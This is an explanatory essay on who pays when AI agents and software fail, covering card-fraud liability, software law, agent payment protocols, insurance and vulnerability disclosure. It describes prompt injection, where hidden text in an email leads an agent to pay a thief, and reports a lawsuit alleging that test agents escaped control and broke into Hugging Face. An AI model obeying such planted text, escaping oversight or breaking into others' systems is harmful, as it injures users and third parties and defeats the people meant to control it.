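An agent that ignores 99% of hidden instructions has a 63% chance of obeying at least one of 100 independent attempts. Training that cut the attacks' success rate from 1% to 0.1% would reduce this chance to under 10%. But an attacker could raise it back to 63% by sending 1,000 messages, and the extra 900 would cost seven cents at the 2008 price of spam.

Attempts to trick an agent are not really independent. If the agent resists one trick, rewordings of it will probably fail too, which helps the defender. But an attacker can practise on his own account and send only the messages that worked. Since many people use the same model, the same message may then work on many of their agents before the company notices and retrains the model.

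A missed message also does more damage when it reaches an agent. Spam in an inbox has to persuade a person, and even among the 10,522 visits to the fake Storm pharmacy, only one in 376 led to a sale. An agent with access to its owner's accounts can act on a message within seconds, and might forward confidential mail or pay a false invoice before the owner sees anything. A filter that blocks 99.9% of bad messages, which is excellent for an inbox, may not be enough for an agent that can move money.

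At the Storm botnet's rate of one success in 12.4 million messages, a criminal who hired a spammer would have needed to earn about $990 per success to break even. A pharmacy sale brought in a tenth of that. A hijacked agent with access to a company's payments could bring in far more, so prompt injection might be profitable even at success rates too low for any benchmark to detect.

The harm could still stay low where attacking agents brings little profit. Criminals have less reason to attack agents while few agents control anything valuable and deceiving people directly works so well. This may partly explain why Google found mostly pranks. If so, the rarity of serious attacks is weak evidence that agents are secure. Developers can also reduce what criminals gain from a successful attack. OpenAI's agent is designed to ask before it buys something or sends an email. The company also relies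 on users to take precautions. It advises them to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need and to avoid broad requests, such as telling it to review the inbox and do whatever is necessary.

Banks could make stolen money harder to collect, as they did for sellers of counterfeit software. A bank might delay an agent's first payment to a new recipient, giving the owner time to cancel it. But criminals who commit business email compromise evidently still find accounts to receive wire transfers, and banks can't stop an attacker who wants to steal documents or delete files.

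## Liability for card fraud and for defective software

Banks dropped sellers of counterfeit software partly because card networks could fine the banks for keeping them as customers. Liability has shaped the rest of the card business too, but software makers have mostly avoided it by disclaiming responsibility in their licences. The two industries face many of the same criminals, so comparing them is a reasonable way to see how liability affects security.

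### What a cardholder can lose

US law limits what customers lose when somebody else uses their card, and the bank or the shop pays the rest. The limit for a credit card is $50. For a debit card, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, it is $50 if the customer reports the loss within two business days of noticing it and $500 after that. A customer who doesn't report a fraudulent payment within 60 days of receiving the statement may have to bear all later losses.

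In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson compared the American arrangement with the British one. In an American case over a disputed cash withdrawal, the court believed the customer, who said she had not taken the money, over the bank's experts, who said she must have. The Federal Reserve required banks to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove that the customer was cheating. Customers' false claims cost the average US bank only about $15,000 a year. The rule also encouraged banks to invest in encryption and cameras.

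When customers complained about cash machine withdrawals they had not made, British banks told them that the machines could not be wrong, so they must be lying or mistaken, or a relative had robbed them. Anderson describes how this attitude hid theft by the banks' own staff. The banks argued that a computer fault would produce disputed withdrawals all over the country. Most happened near the customer's home, so the banks concluded that the customer had been careless. But an employee who stole a card and its PIN at the local branch would also use a local machine. Complaints caused by staff theft therefore made the banks more confident in their systems. The banks also kept no central record of complaints, so they could not look for patterns.

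In June 1992 a government minister said that errors affected at most two of the three million cash withdrawals made each day. As a lawsuit by hundreds of customers progressed, the banks' official figure rose to one in 250,000, then one in 100,000, then one in 34,000. Anderson guessed that it was one in 10,000. At that rate, about a quarter of customers who withdrew cash once a week for 50 years, or 2,600 times, would encounter an error.

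Anderson was advising the customers in that lawsuit, so he was not neutral, but the banks' own revisions support him. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), write that British banks spent more on security than American ones and still suffered more fraud, though they give no figures. They blame moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the loss. Bank staff knew that nobody would take complaints seriously, so they grew careless.

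### The rule of October 2015

The data on a card's magnetic stripe never changes, so a thief who copies it has a working duplicate. A chip generates a new code for each purchase, so a copied code is useless. Britain had almost finished moving to chip cards by 2006, but US banks still issued stripe cards almost exclusively until about 2015 (Congressional Research Service, *The EMV Chip Card Transition*, 2015). US banks paid for counterfeit fraud, so shops gained little by buying terminals that could read chips. Without those terminals, banks gained little by issuing chip cards.

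In 2011 and 2012 the card networks announced, without a government order, that from 1 October 2015 a shop would pay for counterfeit fraud if the customer's bank had issued a chip card and the shop could not read the chip. *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018) explains the rule.

| Who pays for a counterfeit card used in a shop | Shop has a chip terminal | Shop has no chip terminal |
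|---|---|---|
| Bank has issued a chip card | Bank | Shop |
| Bank has issued only a stripe card | Bank | Bank |

Before the rule, the bank normally paid in all four cases. The networks enforce the rule through chargebacks. When a customer reports a fraudulent payment, the bank takes the money back from the shop's account, and the shop can dispute the chargeback.

Before October 2015, a shop that took $1 million a year in person by card would have saved almost nothing by buying chip terminals for $1,500. Afterwards, merchants lost just over 9 basis points (hundredths of a percent) to fraud on magnetic-stripe payments and about 0.02 basis points on chip payments, according to Hayashi and colleagues. At those rates, the shop would lose about $900 a year with its old terminals and $2 with new ones, so the new ones would pay for themselves in about 20 months.

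A market stall that takes $50,000 a year would save only $45 by upgrading, so it might sensibly keep its old terminal. But its risk could grow as other shops upgraded, because criminals look for places that still accept copied magnetic stripes. Petrol stations had until 2020 to upgrade, and Hayashi and colleagues found that fraud chargebacks rose there too, probably for this reason.

The rule treated some small shops unfairly. A terminal did not protect a shop from liability until a payment processor had certified the terminal, and processors may have served large merchants first. Some shops that bought terminals in time therefore still had to pay for fraud. Visa responded in 2016 by temporarily exempting merchants from counterfeit chargebacks under $25 and limiting how many a bank could make on one account.

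### Less counterfeiting, more fraud online

Visa (2019) reported that by March 2019 counterfeit losses had fallen by 87% at shops that had completed the upgrade and by 62% across all US merchants. The figure for all merchants better measures the rule's effect, because criminals who gave up on upgraded shops could move to others. Visa had promoted the change, but the Federal Reserve (2018) also found a decline in counterfeit fraud, from $3 billion in 2015 to $2.6 billion in 2016, while the chip's share of in-person spending rose from 3% to 26%.

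Later data on debit cards are less encouraging. The Kansas City Fed found that on networks such as Visa and Mastercard, counterfeit fraud fell from 9.0 basis points of in-person spending in 2015 to 6.6 in 2017, then rose to 9.1 in 2021. On the smaller networks that traditionally require a PIN, it fell from 3.2 in 2015 to 1.7 in 2021. In Australia and France, the rate was around 0.1 basis points. One possible reason for the rebound is that criminals attach hidden readers to cash machines and petrol pumps, copy the magnetic stripes, and make cards with deliberately damaged chips, since a terminal that cannot read the chip may use the stripe instead.

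American card networks also chose not to require a PIN for most chip payments, so the chip doesn't stop a thief who has the real card. Fraud with lost and stolen debit cards nearly tripled between 2015 and 2021 on networks like Visa's and Mastercard's.

Chips don't protect online purchases, where the buyer only types in a number. From 2015 to 2016, fraud in shops fell by $0.8 billion and remote fraud rose by $1.2 billion to $4.6 billion, according to the Federal Reserve. Some of this increase would have happened anyway because people were buying more online. By 2023, remote purchases made up almost half the value of debit card spending, according to PYMNTS's *Average Value of Card-Not-Present Debit Transactions Dips, Fed Says*. But Hayashi and colleagues note that remote fraud also increased in many other countries after they adopted chips.

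### Who pays for debit card fraud now

Fraud on the debit cards of large US banks rose from 7.8 cents per $100 spent in 2011 to 17.6 cents in 2023, according to Independent Banker's *Fed report* (2025). Mass Market Retailers, a retail trade publication, gives the shares of these losses that merchants and banks paid. Multiplying the fraud rate by each share gives what each group lost per $100 spent. Cardholders bore the rest.

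| Loss per $10,000 of debit card spending | 2011 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Merchants | $2.99 | $8.80 |
| Banks | $4.66 | $4.99 |
| Cardholders | $0.15 | $3.84 |
| Total | $7.80 | $17.63 |

Fraud more than doubled, but the banks' losses hardly changed. Merchants also pay these banks a fee of 0.05% on each debit payment, or $5 per $10,000, to cover expected fraud. On average, the fee covers all of the banks' fraud losses. A bank with less fraud than average collects the same fee and keeps the difference, so it still has some reason to prevent fraud.

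Liability for online card fraud has moved towards merchants, who generally bear the losses but can do less than banks to prevent them. A bank knows its customer's habits and can ask for a code or a fingerprint. A merchant can screen orders, but it often sees a buyer only once.

The cardholders' growing share is harder to explain. The Kansas City Fed found the increase up to 2021 surprising, since neither the law nor the networks' rules on consumer protection had changed. Customers may be reporting fraud later, or banks may have become stricter about full refunds. If banks have become stricter, American practice has moved closer to the British practice Anderson criticised.

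For counterfeit cards used in shops, the 2015 rule met the three conditions. The chip was hard to copy, the networks could impose the rule through contracts that every bank and shop had signed, and the networks benefited when people trusted the payment system. The rule was also easy to apply, because it was clear whether a shop had a chip terminal. Its weakness was its narrow scope, which let criminals use the stripe as a fallback or move online.

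### Why software makers seldom pay

Anderson and Moore generalise from the British banks that a system is likely to fail when the people guarding it don't suffer from its failure. They argue that the law should therefore assign liability to whoever can best manage the risk. They compare an insecure computer on the internet to a source of air pollution. In 2000, a typical virus used infected machines to attack a company's website. A computer's owner might pay $20 to save his own hard disk, but would be less willing to pay that to protect Microsoft.

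Software makers could prevent many flaws, but customers rarely reward them for it. Anderson and Moore explain this with a standard model of the used-car market. Suppose a town has 50 good cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers will then offer at most the average, $1,500. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so mostly bad cars remain and the price falls towards $1,000. Software buyers can't measure security either, so a company that spends an extra year testing its product can't charge much more and may lose the market to a faster rival.

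Licences protect software makers from most claims over defects. A typical licence offers the program "as is", with no warranty that it works, and limits damages to the price paid. US commercial law usually allows such terms between businesses. In 1993 the construction company M.A. Mortenson prepared a bid with a program from Timberline Software, and a bug made the bid about $1.95 million too low. Timberline knew about the bug and had given some other customers a corrected version. The supreme court of Washington state nevertheless upheld the licence in 2000, which limited Mortenson's claim to the price of the software.

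Victims who never signed a licence face another obstacle, the economic loss rule. In most US states, somebody who suffers only a financial loss from a defective product cannot sue its maker for negligence. A driver injured by a faulty brake can sue, but a shop that cannot trade for a week because of a faulty program usually has to rely on its contract. Courts mainly reason that buyers and sellers can divide financial risks between them in the price, and that financial losses spread so far that a small mistake could bring unlimited claims. Traffic from the Slammer worm, for example, led to cancelled flights, so without the rule, airlines, passengers and their employers could all have sued Microsoft over a single programming error.

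There are exceptions for serious misconduct. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines put its losses at over $500 million, while CrowdStrike argued that its contract with Delta limited its liability to a small fraction of that. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed Delta to pursue a claim of gross negligence, which can override such a limit. Few victims lose enough to justify such a lawsuit.

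### The European Union's two laws

The European Union has abandoned the idea that software makers can disclaim responsibility. In 2024 it passed two laws, one on how companies must build and maintain products and another on compensating people harmed by defective products.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that connects to a device or network. Manufacturers must design such products securely, release them without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. The law entered into force on 10 December 2024. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, but most of their other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Regulators can fine a company up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

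The revised Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. They must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but a court can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses to disclose evidence. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to adopt it into national law. A missing security update can make a product defective. The manufacturer is still liable if a hacker exploited the flaw, and it cannot exclude this liability in a licence.

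The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that the victim did not use for work. It does not cover purely financial losses, and businesses cannot claim under it. If an agent deletes a family's photographs, they may have a claim against its maker under the directive, but not if it sends £2,000 of their money to a fraudster.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers installed programs and the remote services they need, but largely leaves out services that people use only through a website. An agent that runs entirely on its maker's servers may therefore fall outside the act, although the directive on compensation covers software however people receive it.

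The United States has no equivalent of either law. In 2023 the Biden administration proposed making software companies liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions, but Congress did not pass such a law. American victims depend on contracts, state law, and regulators who can act against false claims about security. Some states are testing how far existing law reaches. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, arguing that ChatGPT is a defective product. The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman...* calls this approach unusual and says it could set a precedent.

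### Small companies and volunteers

Critics of software liability worry most about small companies and open-source developers. A $50,000 security audit costs a company with $1 million in sales 5% of its revenue, but it is a negligible share of Microsoft's. Volunteers who give code away earn no money from it to pay damages, and they cannot control who uses it. If the law made them liable, many would stop publishing code that commercial software depends on.

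Both EU laws exempt free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. But a company that sells a product containing such code is responsible for the whole product, and the Cyber Resilience Act requires it to check the components and report flaws to their maintainers. Foundations that support open-source projects intended for commercial use have lighter duties and face no fines. Small companies get no general exemption, though regulators cannot fine the smallest ones for missing the first reporting deadline.

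This answers the objection for volunteers better than for small companies, whose compliance costs remain high relative to their sales. It also leaves some flaws that nobody is well placed to fix. Anderson and Moore point out that a program's correctness can depend on its least careful programmer. That programmer may be an unpaid volunteer the seller has never met. But the seller can at least afford to inspect the code, pay for repairs or choose another component, which the final user can rarely do.

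Software liability is also difficult because nobody has found a test for secure software as simple as checking for a chip terminal. Large programs always contain flaws, so a law that punished every flaw would make every developer liable. A law that requires reasonable care leaves courts to decide what was reasonable, after years of argument. Specific duties, such as providing updates for five years or removing known vulnerabilities before release, come closer to the clarity of the card rule.

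### When an agent buys the wrong thing

An agent can buy something on its user's behalf without the user seeing the order. Nearly every US state has an electronic transactions law that recognises contracts made this way. If a user asks for size 10 shoes and the agent orders size 11, the user normally has to rely on the shop's returns policy. Consumers in the EU can cancel most online purchases within 14 days, whoever made the mistake.

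It is less clear who pays when an attacker tricks an agent. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a plumber's bill, and hidden text in an email makes it send the money to a thief. The American limits on customers' losses apply to unauthorised payments. For debit cards and bank transfers, the rules normally count a payment as authorised if the customer gave the card or password to the person who made it and had not told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. A bank could argue that the user gave the agent access and must accept what it did. The user could reply that the thief obtained the payment by fraud, and the rules do protect customers when a thief gets their card details by robbery or fraud. But the people who wrote the rules did not have in mind a thief who never had the details and only influenced a program that did.

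British consumers are also protected when a fraudster tricks them into making a payment. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund most such victims up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. This gives the receiving bank a reason to look for fraudsters' accounts. Regulators designed the rule for deceived people, so a claim could still lead to a dispute if the fraudster deceived the customer's software instead.

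| What goes wrong | Who probably pays | Who could best prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| A thief's agent shops online with a stolen card number | Usually the shop | The bank, by checking that the cardholder approved the agent |
| The agent orders the wrong size | The user, unless the shop takes it back | The agent's maker |
| Hidden text makes the agent pay a thief | The user or the bank, depending on how courts read the rules | The agent's maker, and the bank that receives the money |
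| A genuine shop takes the money and sends nothing | The shop, through a chargeback | The shop |

The agent's maker is not in the middle column because its terms usually limit what it owes. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, have capped its liability to consumers at $100 or what they paid for the service in the previous year, whichever is greater. Local law can override such a cap, but a user who loses $2,000 would have to go to court to find out whether it does.

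### Payment rules for agents

Payment companies have designed ways to record what a user allowed an agent to do. Google published its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 with the support of Mastercard, PayPal and others. The protocol uses signed statements called mandates. If the user is present, they sign the final basket and price. If the agent will shop later on its own, they sign an instruction in advance with conditions such as a maximum price. The shop and the bank can then check the purchase against the mandate. In the plumber's case, a mandate naming the plumber's account would have exposed the false payment, unless the hidden text had already influenced the mandate the user signed.

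Mastercard's Agent Pay gives an agent a substitute card number that works only for that agent and within set limits, so a thief who copies it cannot use it freely. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol has agents sign their requests, which helps shops tell approved shopping agents from hostile programs.

These designs provide evidence for a dispute but do not by themselves determine who pays. In most cases the ordinary card rules still apply, and they generally make the shop liable for remote fraud. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe kept this arrangement in their Agentic Commerce Protocol, also from September 2025. The shop remains the official seller, can refuse suspicious orders, and handles refunds and disputes, even when the customer buys through an assistant that the shop cannot retrain.

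The card networks could correct this with a rule like the one from 2015. An agent's maker would pay when the agent went outside the limits in a mandate, a shop would pay when it accepted an order without checking the mandate, and the user would pay for poor choices within the limits. Each party would then pay for the failure it could most easily have prevented. The networks could enforce such a rule because an agent needs their approval to pay by card. They would also profit if people trusted agents with more purchases.

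Such a rule would stop fewer thefts than the chip did in shops. Limits on price and recipient can work even against an attacker who adapts, because ordinary code can enforce them. But a user who lets an agent buy shoes from any shop for under £100 has also let it buy from a fake shop. The rule would also not cover cryptocurrency payments or bank transfers, which do not go through the card networks, and criminals would probably switch to those methods, as they once moved online.

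### California's suit against OpenAI

No contract covers the harm that an agent does to a stranger. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November. Hugging Face had not agreed to the test and could not bargain over the risk, so the usual argument for leaving financial losses to contracts does not apply.

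The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about its precautions. According to the complaint, OpenAI removed or left out protections while testing its models, missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It argues that internet users should not have to pay to protect themselves from a company's unsafe experiments, a position close to Anderson and Moore's principle.

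The state is suing under its laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which are activities that endanger or obstruct the community. Boone reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. Johnson quotes the charge in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages.

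OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that since the break-in the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions. He said the company had cooperated with the attorney general and would continue to.

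OpenAI's reply is a reasonable complaint about fairness, since other laboratories' agents have also broken into outside systems. But it is weaker as a defence of OpenAI's conduct, because American courts decided long ago, in a case about tugboats without radios, that a whole industry's normal practice can be careless. The stronger defence would be that OpenAI took the precautions experts then considered adequate. To judge that, the court will need detailed evidence about OpenAI's testing.

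The suit could give AI companies a reason to test more safely, even though it does not seek compensation for Hugging Face. An order to change testing methods or surrender profits could be expensive, but civil penalties might be too small to matter to OpenAI. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so 80 violations would cost at most $200,000. The total would be far larger if the court counted each customer who relied on a misleading statement as a separate violation. The suit is also slower and less predictable than a card rule, under which a shop could calculate its losses in advance.

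### Insurers and AI losses

Insurance could replace uncertain liability with a regular premium. An insurer that charges careless companies more gives them a reason to improve their security before anything goes wrong. Anderson and Moore thought insurance could eventually produce good data on security risks, but they also explained why insurers avoid some of those risks. Many companies use the same software, so one flaw can lead to claims from all of them at once.

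Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million because of an AI agent. If the losses are independent, the insurer should expect about ten claims a year and will almost never see more than 25. If all the companies use the same model, and a single new attack works on every one of them, the average may still be ten claims a year, but they could arrive as 1,000 claims in one year out of a hundred, costing the insurer $1 billion that year. The insurer would have to hold far more money in reserve and charge higher premiums. Anderson and Moore doubted that even Microsoft could buy insurance if the law made it pay for all the damage from flaws in its software.

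Some insurers have excluded AI-related claims from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for several kinds of policy, which applies to almost any claim arising from the use of AI. Businesses whose policies contain such exclusions must bear the losses themselves or buy separate cover.

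Separate insurance for AI systems is new. In 2025 the company Armilla began offering insurance, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, against losses from AI systems that perform worse than expected. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance with tests of agents against its own security standard. If large customers demanded such cover, an agent would have to pass the tests for its maker to win their business. But insurers have few past claims on which to base prices, and an agent's test results may be a poor guide to its security after its maker replaces the underlying model.

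Insurance also works only if the insured company would otherwise have to pay. If an agent's maker caps its liability to customers at $100 in its terms, it has little reason to insure against their losses, so the customers end up buying the policies. They can limit an agent's permissions and choose a safer product, but they cannot make the model harder to trick.

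## Reporting flaws, patching them and policing shared code

An insured company still has to wait for someone to fix the software it uses. The response to the Morris worm was improvised, but software makers and researchers have since developed a routine for reporting and fixing flaws. That routine worked tolerably well when finding a flaw took skill and time, but AI models now find flaws much faster than people can fix them.

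### How a flaw gets from discovery to patch

1. Somebody finds a flaw and works out how to trigger it. This is often a researcher with no connection to the product.
2. The finder reports it privately to the software's maker, or to the volunteers who maintain it. If nobody answers, or if the flaw affects many makers, a coordinator can pass the report on.
3. The maker reproduces the problem to confirm that it is real and judges how serious it is.
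4. An authorised body, often the maker itself, reserves a number for the flaw on a public list called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures).
5. The maker writes a patch and checks that it breaks nothing else. Companies that distribute the software may get the patch early under an embargo, a promise to keep it secret until an agreed time.
6. The maker releases the patch and announces the flaw together, because anyone can compare the new code with the old and see what changed.
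7. Users install the patch. Those who delay are in more danger than before the announcement.

The US Defense Department's research agency founded the main coordinator, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, within weeks of the Morris worm. CERT takes reports, finds the right people to receive them and publishes warnings. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, started the CVE list in 1999 to give every flaw a single name. Before that, security tools had each used their own names, so a company with two scanners could not easily tell whether they had found two problems or the same one twice.

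In 1995, Netscape began paying outsiders to report flaws in its browser, and many companies now offer such bug bounties. A bounty gives the finder a legal way to sell a flaw, but other buyers will usually pay more. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that someone who finds a severe flaw in open-source software has a financial incentive to sell it to brokers, criminals or governments.

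Makers could also ignore a report, so finders began to set deadlines, after which they publish the flaw whether or not a patch exists. CERT adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000, and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, made 90 days the best-known standard after 2014.

There is fairly good evidence that this pressure works. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that a vendor was almost two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once the flaw was public. Vendors also responded more slowly when the disclosure did not come from CERT. Project Zero's records show that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. That trend has no comparison group, and Project Zero mostly deals with large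 companies. These findings also cover only how quickly vendors release patches, and a patch does nothing until users install it, as the Slammer worm showed.

### Hours to attack, weeks to repair

The time between a flaw's disclosure and the first confirmed attack has shrunk. IAPS gives an average of 2.3 years for 2018, 23 days for 2025 and 20 hours for April 2026. Healey says it fell from ten months to three hours in five years.

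The true decline is probably smaller than these figures suggest. A flaw disclosed in 2018 can enter the average with a gap of up to eight years before its first attack, while one disclosed in early 2026 can only enter with a short gap. If the data group flaws by year of disclosure, recent averages will look low even if attackers have not sped up. The average IAPS uses also comes from only 3,529 exploited flaws, while makers and researchers published more than 93,000 CVE entries in 2026 by early November. Attackers never use most flaws, but defenders cannot tell beforehand which ones attackers will pick, and a few hours is too short to find out.

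Meanwhile, flaws that attackers are known to have used are taking longer to fix. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of them, and according to Aspen Digital the median time to fully resolve one has risen from 32 days to 43. Fixes take longer in factories and utilities, which often cannot stop a machine to update it. IAPS cites a survey in which only 15% of organisations with industrial equipment applied patches at least once a month. Nearly half named staff shortages as an obstacle, and a similar share named downtime.

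The volume of flaws has also overwhelmed the people who describe them. A bare CVE entry may include little about how severe a flaw is or which products contain it. NIST used to add this information to every entry in its National Vulnerability Database, and many companies' scanning tools rely on it. In April 2026, with about 300 new entries arriving a day, NIST began analysing only those it considers a priority. A small company whose software isn't a priority now has to assess the flaws in it itself or pay somebody to do so.

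### What Mythos found and who fixed it

In the same month, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the model behind much of Healey's forecast of mass vulnerability. It withheld the model from the public and gave about 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in June.

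Companies that searched their own code found many flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, says that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. By October, Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws from the programme's first four months, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

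Open-source software was much harder to repair. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects with Mythos, which by May had reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

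Some of that gap was a matter of timing, since most reports were well short of 90 days old. But it did not close. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's public ledger:

| Anthropic's ledger of open-source flaws | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
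| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |

VulnCheck calls this a staggering failure. It sells information about vulnerabilities, so it is a competitor of sorts, and its headline comparison is a little unfair. Maintainers cannot fix flaws nobody has reported to them, and as of September Anthropic had sent them only about 2,100 of its findings. Roughly a tenth of those were fixed, which is poor, but much better than 202 out of 26,153. The ledger also seems to omit some fixes, since VulnCheck itself traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic's work.

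The quality of the reports is a more serious problem. Anthropic says over 94% of the findings it has checked are real. In October it launched a scanning service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program built into a vast number of devices, rejected 19 of its 34 published reports. They confirmed six, all of low severity, and had not yet assessed the other nine.

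Outsiders cannot check the full list, because publishing unpatched flaws would help attackers. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that the company was in effect asking people to trust it. Anthropic partly addresses this by publishing a hash of each report, a short code calculated from the report's text. When Anthropic later releases the report, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text has not changed since the hash was published. This shows that the report existed by that date, but not that the flaw it describes is real.

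Anthropic attributes the difference between companies and open-source projects to who does the repairs. Business customers used another of its models to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and several asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* reports that the company has since offered $35 million in credits for its models to help secure open-source software, compared with $4 million in earlier donations. Credits can pay for checking reports and drafting patches, but they don't give maintainers an income. The Hacker News also notes that AI-written patches can introduce new flaws, so someone still has to review them.

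### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives an unusually frank history of two critical flaws in it. The more dangerous flaw occurred when a request reached PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment. PHP then left half-finished data in memory and later treated it as valid. On a common kind of server, an attacker could use this to run their own code without logging in.

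A developer saw the first signs of the problem in 2024, while fixing something an outside audit had found. Nobody knew how to exploit it. The security team considered several repairs, but one would break existing software, another might let attackers crash servers, and another required changes to many third-party add-ons. The team needed consensus and could not reach it, so work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls the delay a structural failure.

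The security firm Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 under an OpenAI programme and reported a working attack on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day. A person had noticed the weakness two years earlier, but this AI-assisted research ended the argument by proving that it mattered. The foundation had also had PHP scanned with Mythos earlier in the year, but it does not credit that scan with the discovery.

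*Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), an interview with an engineer who worked on the patch, describes how it was distributed. PHP's developers publish source code, but most users get PHP from distributors such as Debian and Red Hat, or in ready-made images that other people build from those distributors' versions. The team gave distributors the patch in advance and helped firewall companies such as Cloudflare prepare rules to block the attack on unpatched sites.

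| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| 20 October | The two CVE numbers begin to circulate online |
| 21 October | Chainguard, a distributor, publishes patched images more than six hours early, and PHP then releases its patches |
| 23 October | Botnets are active, but researchers know of no successful attack |
| 27 October | CISA and researchers have confirmed successful attacks |

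Chainguard's chief executive said that reports of attacks justified releasing the fix early. Barnes (2026) says in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports do not hold up. Although Amazon's record shows that somebody had a head start, Chainguard protected its own customers but left others exposed for the six more hours they had to wait, during which an attacker could study its patch.

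Hundreds of websites went offline on 21 October as companies and governments took precautions, Greig reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026). The expected wave of break-ins did not follow. About a week after the release, the security practitioner Sanabria had seen successful attacks only on honeypots (decoy servers that researchers set up to attract attackers) and knew of no actual breach. As far as he could tell, none of the publicly available exploits worked. In December, Irei asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the industry had overreacted.

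It is unclear whether the quiet means that the emergency measures worked or that the flaws were too difficult for most attackers. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, thinks both are partly responsible and expects many servers to stay unpatched for a long time. Still, the patch came 71 days after Calif's report, well within the usual 90, even though the same team had been unable to make the repair for two years. The institutions worked once people with money and time made the problem a priority.

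### Whether AI discovery will favour defenders

Anthropic expects AI to eventually make software much safer. Each patch permanently removes a flaw wherever someone installs it, and software makers can search new code for flaws before outsiders see it. The fall in Android's memory errors supports part of this. The backlog is also more manageable when divided among projects. Anthropic projected in May that its scans had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, an average of fewer than four per project. At the average of two weeks per patch, a project that fixed four flaws one at a time would need about eight weeks. Some projects have far more than four, though, and more scans will follow.

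One argument against is that the defenders' head start is short. Aspen Digital reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, only four to seven months behind the leading models. The security researcher Niels Provos reproduced some of Mythos's findings with older public models by giving them better supporting software. Also, no AI company monitors what an attacker does with a downloaded model.

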